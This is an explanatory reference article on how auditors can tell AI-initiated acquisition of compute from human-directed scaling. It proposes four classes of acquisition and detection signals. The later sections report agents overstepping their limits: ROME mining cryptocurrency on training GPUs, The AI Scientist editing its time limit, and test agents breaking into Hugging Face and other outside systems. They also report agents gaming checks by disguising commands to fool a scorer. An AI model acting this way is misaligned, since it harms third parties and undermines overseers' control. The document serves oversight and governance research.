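# How to tell AI-initiated acquisition of compute from human-directed scaling

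## Background: how compute is acquired and where AI systems take part

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them. Engineers often measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the most common kind of AI chip, in use for one hour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

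The usual explanation for such growth is human-directed scaling, in which people propose the capacity, approve it and use it for purposes they chose. But AI systems now take part too. AI agents use software tools to act over many steps, with limited human direction at each step. They can start jobs on a company's machines or rent new ones. Managers also read forecasts and proposals that language models helped to draft. Auditors, boards and regulators may therefore need to establish whether the people responsible or an AI system initiated a particular acquisition.

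How hard it is to tell AI-initiated acquisition of compute from human-directed scaling depends on whether the acquisition is investment, allocation or provisioning. In investment, a developer signs contracts for chips, buildings and power well before it needs them. In allocation, it divides the capacity it has among teams and projects. In provisioning, it puts a particular part of that capacity to use by starting a job or renting a machine.

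| Level | Who normally decides | Time from decision to use | Records | Where an AI system can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Executives and the board | Months to five years | Contracts, board papers, securities filings, permits | As adviser to the people who decide, or author of their papers |
| Allocation | Research and product leaders | Days to months | Quotas, internal budgets, planning documents | As scheduler, or author of the case for a project |
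| Provisioning | An engineer, or software that runs under an engineer's account | Minutes to days | Job logs, cloud audit logs, invoices | As an agent that launches jobs or rents machines |

### Investment

Outsiders can sometimes trace quite far who holds the authority to invest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes who elects its directors. A trust with financially disinterested trustees can appoint and remove a majority of the board, while a founder-controlled company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

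Large-scale compute costs too much for one person to commit the money quietly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. New compute also takes a long time to come online. Using figures to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated a delay of about half a year for a purchase of tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years for a data centre and four to five years for a new chip factory. Some projects go faster. xAI finished its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. A cloud provider can also deliver sooner if it already has sites under way. Anthropic said in April 2026 that an agreement with Amazon would bring it meaningful capacity within three months.

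These delays make growth in compute harder to attribute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic links its mid-2026 revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. A jump in available compute this month may just be an old order arriving. Checking whether an AI system influenced that order requires examining the drafts and the models in use when people placed it, and the developer may since have retired those models.

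The buyer also can't easily reverse such a decision. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its customers use. Its contract with Amazon, for at least $110 billion, runs to April 2036, and Anthropic can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Bad advice on such a decision, whether from a person or a machine, would have consequences for years.

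Investment leaves more public traces than anything else a developer does with compute. Epoch AI dates the construction of American sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Power supply adds to these records, since many large sites rely on natural gas turbines, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains, and Epoch's researchers also read air-quality permits. Where direct evidence is missing, they assume 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and their estimate of a site's cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two. A permit can date a building and help to size it, but it doesn't show who first proposed it. Finding that out requires the board papers and their drafts, which stay inside the company.

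An AI system cannot sign a lease in its own name, so it can influence investment only through people. It may summarise the market for an executive, build the demand forecast or write the first draft of the proposal. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, described his routine in an interview as "I think with AI and work with my colleagues" (cited in Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The report that cites him, *AI Behind Closed Doors* from the safety organisation Apollo Research, also mentions misleading strategic advice to a company's leadership as a possible threat, but leaves it outside the scope of its analysis.

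### Allocation

Once a company has computing capacity, it must divide it among users, whose demand usually exceeds supply. Google's own AI chips, called tensor-processing units or TPUs, serve its search business, its paying cloud customers and researchers at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Former employees describe the resulting competition in *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star. Projects that may improve Gemini, Google's main model, have the best chance of getting computing time. According to Andrew Dai, who worked at Google at the time, a large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work. Anna Goldie, who left to found a company, said she no longer needs permission from some ten layers of management.

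At Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, researchers received credits and used them to buy chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Goldie recalled that people pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Although this was friendly cooperation, it meant that the account charged for a job did not reliably identify the person who wanted it, well before agents added to the difficulty.

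Outsiders can see very little of how an AI company allocates its compute. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The same article estimates from the published accounts that serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Public information is not much more detailed than this. Epoch AI can say only that Google DeepMind's stock of compute at the end of 2025 was between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip), because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips.

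Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, took only a small share of research compute at the three developers it examined, including OpenAI. Frontier companies also spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. An extra job is probably easier to overlook among thousands of experiments than inside a single run that the whole company watches.

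AI can take part in allocating compute through the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines and sets when they run. But most automatic scheduling doesn't involve AI. Cloud software has long added servers when traffic rises and removed them when it falls, following rules that an engineer wrote. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic has built a coordination layer that distributes work across four families of chips, a description that fits conventional software as well as an AI system. The fact that no person triggered an allocation is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that an AI system chose it.

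An AI system can also influence compute allocation in a less obvious way, by running experiments and writing up the results. Leaders rank projects based on reported results, so the system can affect the ranking without any access to the scheduler.

### Provisioning

Compute can be provisioned quickly. A job on a cluster a company already controls can start within minutes if machines are free. On the open market, Epoch AI estimates roughly no delay for rentals worth up to about $30 million. Google Cloud accepts some reservations as little as six hours ahead, and Amazon Web Services lets a customer reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks at first. Unusual bursts of rental often have an ordinary cause. Anthropic, for example, buys short-term compute, typically at a higher price per unit, when demand exceeds the capacity it has ordered.

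Requests for compute leave detailed records. A cluster's job log normally holds the account, the number of chips, and the start and end times. A cloud provider's audit log holds the credential behind each request, and the provider later sends an invoice. Because these records identify accounts, an agent that uses an engineer's credentials will appear in the log under the engineer's name.

An AI system can acquire compute most directly at this level, with no person in between. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the ability to launch training runs among the permissions that a developer may give its internal systems but would never give a customer's chatbot. Stix and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that systems that help train their successors will receive large amounts of compute, but in 2025 they had no public evidence of what access such systems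 had. Some evidence has since appeared. OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

Across the three levels, larger acquisitions of compute take longer. An agent with a valid credential could start a job in minutes, but its budget and the rental market limit how much compute it can acquire. A gigawatt site would provide far more, but would take a year or longer and require the agreement of many people.

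### Why an AI system might seek compute

The theoretical concern about AI systems acquiring resources predates today's systems. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a sufficiently capable goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources whatever its goal, unless its designers take specific steps to prevent it. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that certain intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals. On this argument, an AI system could seek compute without valuing it for its own sake, because more compute lets it reason for longer, run more copies of itself or test more ideas.

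Training can produce the same behaviour more simply. Suppose an agent is rewarded for tuning a model before a deadline, with no penalty for using more machines. If running eight parallel jobs instead of one finishes the work sooner and raises the agent's score, training reinforces the habit of starting eight. The agent needs no plan beyond the task. Its extra jobs would probably serve the assigned work and stop when that work ends, whereas a system that sought resources for later use would have reason to keep them. Real cases may not fit either account neatly, as with ROME, an experimental agent that began mining cryptocurrency on its developers' GPUs during training.

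The main doubt about the theory is whether a system will seek resources just because they would be useful. Omohundro and Bostrom reason about agents that choose their actions by the consequences for some goal. Training only adjusts a model until its outputs score well, which may produce a collection of habits and no stable long-run goal that extra compute would serve. Even for an agent that does plan, acquiring more compute can take time and invite detection, which may outweigh the gain on a short task. The theory is a good reason to look for resource-seeking, but it helps almost not at all in estimating how often such behavior occurs.

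### Internal deployment

Much of the relevant activity happens inside AI developers, where outsiders cannot observe it. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper define it in nearly the same words. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to "exclusively". They include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The broader definition is better for questions about compute, because an agent with access to its developer's cluster has that access whether or not the model is also on sale.

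Companies often use AI systems internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release in 2023. Internal systems may also have fewer restrictions than the public versions. Kwon and Casper note that companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. Inside the company, one AI system may call on others, so a job may start several steps after the last human instruction.

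When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors examine it. While a model is used only inside the company, outsiders learn just what the developer chooses to tell them. They can track investment in compute through satellite images and securities filings, but an AI system can act at that stage only through people. The job logs that would reveal an agent acting alone are private.

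Laws have begun to cover developers' internal use of AI, but only to a limited extent. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper observe that these summaries are confidential, omit the underlying evaluation data and can't be independently verified. They find the same lack of verification in New York's RAISE Act. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also disclose the monthly average share of internal inference (the running of trained models) that goes to internally deployed models, and a list of prohibited uses, such as access to GPU clusters. They concede that compute figures could expose research strategy and push competitors to speed up, and suggest that developers give sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. The inference figure could alert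 a regulator to a shift towards internal use, but tracing who or what requested the extra capacity would still require the company's own logs.

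## Deciding who initiated an acquisition

Since job logs and invoices identify only accounts, they rarely settle who set an acquisition in motion. Even an engineer who really did start a job may have done so because an agent recommended it. A reviewer has to compare the logs with what people asked for, what they approved and what the machines did. Four questions cover most of this work:

1. Who first proposed the acquisition?
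2. Did a person entitled to grant it approve it, knowing its use?
3. Does the use serve the assigned task?
4. Would people have acquired the compute without the AI system's contribution?

### What the questions ask

In the question "Who first proposed it?", "it" means acquiring the compute, not the task the compute is for. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), and the agent requests a second machine to finish sooner. The agent proposed that acquisition, even though the engineer proposed the task. Tracing every case back to the first human instruction would make every acquisition human-initiated, because today's models act only after someone or something prompts them.

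Second-hand accounts can easily misidentify who proposed an acquisition. For example, the system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's capabilities and risks, described the model trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a test that blocks bots. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. Since the prompts and transcript aren't public, outsiders can't check what other hints the model received.

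An acquisition is approved only if a person with authority over the compute agreed to it and knew what it was for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a similar standard for agents that act online, where third parties should be able to verify that the actor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person and that it has permission for specific actions. A manager who gives an agent a budget and a purpose has approved in advance any acquisition that fits both, so nobody needs to sign off each machine.

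A signature on a misleading request does not count as approval in this sense. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems outside human control, describes a hypothetical agent that gains extra compute by submitting legitimate-looking requests. Each request might carry a genuine signature from someone who did not know how the compute would be used. Approval is also hard to establish when permissions are automated. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that select an agent's permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task, and that choice may depend on a model. A reviewer then has to find out whether a person set an outer limit on those permissions.

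Checking whether the compute is used for the assigned task is partly a way to check whether the approval covers that use. For example, permission to test a model on a machine doesn't extend to mining cryptocurrency on it.

The remaining question is what people would have done without the AI system. For example, an AI system may have drafted the proposal for a new cluster after executives had already decided to build one. Logs cannot settle this question directly, but a company can run experiments that compare people's decisions with and without an AI system's advice.

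### Four classes of acquisition

The answers sort acquisitions into four classes. Their names are this reference's working labels, not established legal or technical terms.

| Class | Who first proposed it? | Did an entitled person approve it, knowing its use? | Does the use serve the assigned task? | Would people have acquired it without the AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed | A person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
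| Delegated | Usually an AI system, within a limit and purpose that a person set | Yes, often in advance | Yes | Either |
| Unauthorised AI-initiated | An AI system | No, or not for this use | Either | Usually no |
| AI-influenced | Either | Yes | Yes | No, or not in this amount or at this time |

Approval is the easiest place to start. If an AI system obtained or diverted the compute and no approval covers its actual use, the acquisition is unauthorised, even if it helped with the task. If an approval covers the use and the AI system obtained the compute itself, the acquisition is delegated. If people obtained the compute, the counterfactual question separates human-directed from AI-influenced acquisitions. An employee who secretly uses company chips for a private project falls outside all four classes, because no AI system initiated the misuse.

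AI influence need not involve wrongdoing. A good demand forecast should change what a company buys. An acquisition can stay in this class even if the forecast is bad. If an AI system overstates demand and the board buys servers that customers then use as planned, the board still knew what it was approving. But if the system misstates what the servers will do, the board hasn't approved their real use, and the acquisition is unauthorised.

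The classes apply to individual decisions, because the same agent may take part in more than one class of decision. Suppose an agent argues for a larger budget, its manager agrees, and the agent rents more machines. The budget increase is AI-influenced if the manager would not otherwise have made it, while the rentals are delegated.

### Four cases

#### A rule-based autoscaler

An engineer might set an autoscaler (software that adds and removes servers by rule) to add a server whenever processor load stays above 70% for five minutes, up to a limit of 40. The autoscaler may then add ten servers while everyone responsible is asleep. The acquisition is still human-directed because a person chose the rule, the limit and the purpose in advance.

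Large data centres also use fixed rules for more complicated decisions. *A Reference Architecture for Datacenter Scheduling* (2018) describes how Borg, Google's job scheduler, monitors each task's resource use in real time and makes unused capacity available to lower-priority jobs. When the original task needs the capacity back, Borg interrupts those jobs.

The classification changes if a language model makes the choices. In *EvoAlloc* (2026), a language model decides how to spend a fixed budget of evaluations during an automated search for better programs. It outperformed a version with fixed guidance that the researchers had refined by hand, so developers have a reason to adopt such allocators. The model's choices count as delegated as long as people set the budget and the purpose.

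#### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind that uses language models to revise a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a method of scoring the results (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). Google applied AlphaEvolve to the problem of stranded capacity in Borg. Processors are stranded when they are free but new jobs can't use them because the machine has run out of memory.

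AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing which machine should run a waiting job. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would be like adding 7,000 machines without buying any.

The rule is short enough to write out. For each machine that could run the job, let *c* be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. The rule gives the machine a score:

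score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score. A machine scores higher when the job would use little of its free capacity, and when the job would use similar shares of its processors and memory, so that neither runs out long before the other. The formula does not depend on who submitted the job or why, so a reviewer can see that it does not favour jobs started by an AI system. This would be much harder to establish if a neural network placed the jobs.

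AlphaEvolve found the scheduling rule, but people chose the problem, tested the rule on recent workloads and rolled it out across Google's fleet. AlphaEvolve did not obtain any of the recovered compute for itself. Without its rule, Google's engineers would probably have recovered this capacity later or not at all. The decision to deploy the rule was therefore AI-influenced, with full human approval. Each job placement since then has followed a fixed rule, as with the autoscaler.

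The 0.7% is Google's own measurement. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated it in December 2025, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) gives no new scheduling figure. The paper calls the agent a core component of Google's infrastructure and says Google regularly uses it in designing its next generation of AI chips. As the agent contributes to more of the infrastructure, it will become harder to estimate how much compute Google would have had without it.

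#### An agent that rents a machine within its budget

An engineer gives an agent $500 to run a set of experiments this week, and the agent rents a GPU machine for $180. The agent chooses the provider, machine and rental time, and no person sees the request. This is still delegated acquisition, because the engineer had already granted the money for that purpose.

A budget is only useful if something enforces it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks an agent's transactions against both a limit per transaction and a limit on the total. The total limit stops an agent from exceeding its budget through many small rentals. The protocol also reserves the amount before it issues a single-use credential, so two simultaneous requests can't spend the same money. If the agent in the example spent $600, the last $100 would be unauthorised even if the experiments needed it.

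#### An agent that uses an approved machine for another purpose

If an engineer approves eight GPUs for testing a model and an agent uses two of them to train a different model, this is an unauthorised acquisition by diversion, because nobody approved those two GPUs for training. This is true even though the company has bought nothing new, the invoice is correct and the job runs under the right account. ROME made the same kind of acquisition when it mined cryptocurrency on its developers' GPUs.

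Access controls may not catch such a case. Bollinger and colleagues note that infrastructure traces become less useful when an institution has already given an agent all the access it needs. A reviewer then has to compare what the agent did with what people wanted it to do, and the answer may depend on how the permission was worded. Permission to use the GPUs "for evaluating the model" would cover an extra test that the agent devised, while permission "for these twelve tests" would not.

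### Which signals separate the classes

A signal helps to classify an acquisition only if it is more common under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | unauthorised AI-initiated) / P(signal | human-directed)

Here P(signal | explanation) is the probability of observing the signal if that explanation is true. A ratio of 1 means the signal provides no information, while a ratio of 10 means the signal is ten times as probable if an AI system acted without permission as it is under the other explanation. The probability that an AI system was responsible also depends on how often AI systems acquire compute without permission.

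Growth in compute has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In an invented example, a developer's use of compute rises in 95% of the months when an agent diverts capacity and in 90% of the months when none does, which gives a ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Growth is routine at companies such as Anthropic, whose compute spending nearly quadrupled in a year. High utilisation is just as uninformative, because idle chips are expensive and a well-run company should keep its cluster busy.

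Round-the-clock activity is weak evidence that an AI initiated an acquisition, because ordinary training runs also continue overnight. Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts whether timing could distinguish autonomous AI from AI that a person directs, and all three were sceptical. One expected a rogue system to keep human hours. Another thought that an agent without a deadline might divide its work into ordinary steps that look human, without any deception. Either behaviour would make round-the-clock activity less likely in AI-initiated acquisitions, and so less useful for telling them from human-directed ones.

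The same experts considered a system's outputs the most reliable guide, especially when the system does far more than a task requires. They were judging cyberattacks, though, and had no confirmed autonomous attack to test their view against. In compute cases, excessive thoroughness can suggest that an agent did the work, but it is little evidence of whether anyone allowed it. An agent that runs forty experiments where a person would have run four may have done so within its budget. A likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations, so a signal that separates agents from people may not separate delegated from unauthorised acquisition.

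A missing approval record can be much stronger evidence that an acquisition was unauthorised. If 80% of unauthorised acquisitions lack a record, compared with 2% of human-directed ones, a missing record is 40 times as likely when the acquisition is unauthorised. At a company where engineers often approve jobs in conversation, 40% of legitimate jobs might lack a record, and the ratio would fall to 2. The value of this signal therefore depends largely on how well the company records its ordinary work.

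A mismatch between stated and actual use is informative for a similar reason. People usually run the job they asked for because they want its result. But plans change and colleagues share resources, as at Google Brain, where researchers used the credits of sleeping teammates. A mismatch is stronger evidence when the company has ruled out such arrangements.

Neither signal shows who was responsible, because a person can also start an unapproved job, and the log may name an engineer whose credentials an agent used. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service trace the authority back to the original person. The signals are also nearly useless for detecting AI influence on investment, because an AI-influenced purchase normally has a valid approval and a matching use, as a human-directed one does.

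### When people and agents share the initiative

One objection to the whole scheme is that people and agents increasingly work together, so initiation is a matter of degree. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that he had carried out every offensive action through machines, even before language models were common. He suggested that a blend of human and AI work may become the default.

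AlphaEvolve shows why the initiator can be hard to identify even when a person sets up the work. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the workflow begins with a human programmer who configures the task, the starting code and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining what they asked of AlphaEvolve, as its results exposed constraints they had not anticipated. If one of these experts then requested ten times as much compute, the request would reflect both her own judgement and months of the system's output.

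In such a case, there may be no single first proposer. Without the AI system, people might also have bought half as many machines, or the same number a year later. A reviewer can report an estimate of that difference in amount or timing instead of a yes or no.

Approval is less vulnerable to this objection. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contractual relation between a person and an agent. The agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, and software continuously checks whether the resulting chain of delegation permits an action. A clear grant either covers a machine or doesn't, however closely the person and the agent worked on the idea. The main difficulty is vague grants, since an instruction to "improve the model" with no limit on cost or methods could cover almost anything. A reviewer shouldn't call an acquisition unauthorised just because it surprised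 the person who gave such an instruction.

### Whether "initiated" implies intention

The word "initiated" may also suggest that the AI system wanted the compute. Summerfield and colleagues criticise similar language in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. They compare this research with earlier attempts to teach apes human language. Enthusiasm faded after one of the researchers, Herb Terrace, reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues recommend caution about attributing intentions when a simpler explanation is available. An agent that rents a second machine may only be repeating behaviour that training rewarded.

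*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) responds to this kind of worry with a definition of intention that researchers can test through behaviour. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose an agent rents a second machine to finish a job, and the rental delays a colleague's work. If the agent were certain to have the machine anyway, it would have no reason to rent it, so it intended to get the machine. It would still have a reason to rent if the colleague's delay were certain anyway, so the delay was an unintended side effect.

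Under this definition, agents intend the means to their goals as well as the goals. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans. Intention is therefore a poor basis for sorting acquisitions, because an agent that rents a machine within its budget intends to get it just as much as one that exceeds its budget.

The definition could still help testers probe an agent's purpose. They could guarantee that the task would succeed without the extra machine and observe whether the agent rents it anyway. If it does, either the task was not its only reason or it rents machines out of habit, and the test can't easily distinguish the two. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition matches one based on the agent's beliefs and goals, but only for agents that adapt optimally to changed circumstances. Real language models may not adapt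 optimally.

Legal scholars disagree about whether to attribute intention to AI systems. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense. They worry that laws requiring intention could leave harmful uses of AI free of liability, so they prefer objective standards. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, draw on experiments in which autonomous agents kept to goals and formed new strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific purpose, without making AI systems legal persons. The dispute matters for liability, but a company can establish that an agent exceeded its budget under either view.

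"Initiated" can therefore have a purely causal meaning, as when a faulty sensor initiates an emergency shutdown. An AI system initiates an acquisition if its output starts the process and no person had asked for that compute. None of the four questions requires a reviewer to decide what the system wanted. To judge approval, the reviewer needs records of what people knew and granted. To judge whether the use serves the task, the reviewer compares the jobs with the written purpose. The reviewer can still answer both questions when people and agents developed the idea together, provided that the grant was clear. In such cases it is harder to establish who proposed the acquisition first and what would otherwise have happened, so the line between delegated and unauthorised acquisition is much clearer than the line between human-directed and AI-influenced acquisition.

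## What the recorded cases show

ROME is the clearest recorded case of an agent using compute for a purpose that nobody had approved. In the other main incidents, which came to light in July and August 2026, agents trying to pass cybersecurity tests gained, or tried to gain, access to other organisations' systems. Some of that access let them use machines, but they used it mainly to help with the tests. These incidents therefore show more about how people notice and trace an agent's unapproved actions than about how often agents seek compute.

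### The AI Scientist's time limit

The AI Scientist is a system that uses language models to propose research ideas, write and run experiments, and draft a paper on the results. *The AI Scientist* (Chris Lu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that when some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment run faster. In another run, its code repeatedly relaunched the system, and someone had to stop the growing number of processes by hand.

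The system's developers had given it a machine and authorised experiments of a fixed length. At most, its edit could have gained it more time on that machine. People could read the changed code afterwards, so there was little doubt about the cause. It is less clear whether the system treated the limit as a rule, because its job was to edit code and a time limit in code can look much like any other setting.

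### ROME

A team linked to Alibaba built ROME, an agent for coding and similar work, on one of the company's Qwen models. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access. The team describes the incident in a section on safety data in *Let It Flow* (2025).

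The agent took GPU capacity that the team had already provisioned for training and used it to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection that gave an outside computer a way into an Alibaba Cloud machine. The team had authorised it only to work on its assigned tasks inside the sandbox. None of the prompts contained instructions to mine or open outside connections, and the tasks did not require either.

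The first sign came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to probe the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured controls on outgoing traffic or an intruder, which was sensible because criminals also hijack machines for mining. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals, across several training runs.

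To find the cause, the team compared the firewall alert times with its system and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model logs for those episodes, the team saw the agent start the tool calls and the code that led to the traffic.

This comparison is good evidence against both of the team's first suspicions. Misconfigured controls could explain how the traffic got out, but not why it coincided with the agent's use of tools. An intruder would have had to act repeatedly at the same moments as the agent.

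The comparison is weaker evidence of the agent's intent. The records would look much the same if the agent had downloaded and run a program containing a hidden miner. The team writes that the agent started the calls "proactively", which suggests that it chose to mine. The exact commands would probably show whether it did, but the account doesn't include them.

The account also omits nearly every quantity a reviewer would want, including GPU-hours, dates, the number of affected runs and the amount of money earned or lost. The team statistically analysed its logs but reports only the categories of unsafe behaviour, not how often each occurred. An outsider therefore can't calculate how much compute the agent diverted, or in what share of runs. The account relies on the team's reading of its own logs and mentions no outside review.

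The agent's motive is also unexplained. The team calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually means serving a further goal, but the team doesn't identify one. Mining would not have helped with the tasks, and nothing in the account suggests that the scoring rewarded it. The case fits Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that AI systems will acquire resources, but it isn't strong support for their explanation, because nobody has shown that the agent had any use for the money.

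GPU usage alone might not have revealed the mining. The team's training software switches GPUs between running the agent's attempts and updating the model. *Let It Flow* explains that many GPUs can be underused while a few long attempts finish. A miner could run during these gaps without causing an obvious shortage, and compute accounts that record only which run holds each GPU would show no discrepancy. The firewall detected the mining because miners need to communicate with external machines.

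The team responded by building training examples in which an agent encounters hidden security hazards and acts safely. The team does not report whether the mining stopped.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full ability of its models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, working with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released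 to the public.

The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) lists what the agents obtained. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider.

OpenAI had authorised the agents to install software packages, but not to reach the internet or one another. Their instructions allowed them to reach a solution only through one specified flaw. Even so, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR.

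The first signs appeared weeks earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board of this kind, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July, agents made so many requests to an internal store of software packages that it went down. The next day, investigators found that an intruder with administrator access had changed the store's settings. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

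Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from this record that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more instructive for anyone monitoring compute. Responders had identified the right source by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

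Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate its test runs again. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. As with ROME, investigators found the source by matching two sets of records, but this time the records came from different companies.

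METR then traced the activity to individual agents. It drew 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent reasoned and did, for the action that wrote each message. It concluded that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Several parts of the account remain unverified. OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not check the claims in the company's report. They also left out a later episode in which agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

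The transcripts are also imperfect evidence. At least 96 contain commands that an agent disguised as other commands. All the examples METR found were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI adds that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors receive, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering.

METR also had to rely on AI for much of its reading, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' reasoning, because METR could check the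 counts against the message board itself.

### UK AISI's test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident two weeks later, described in its *Incident Report*. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

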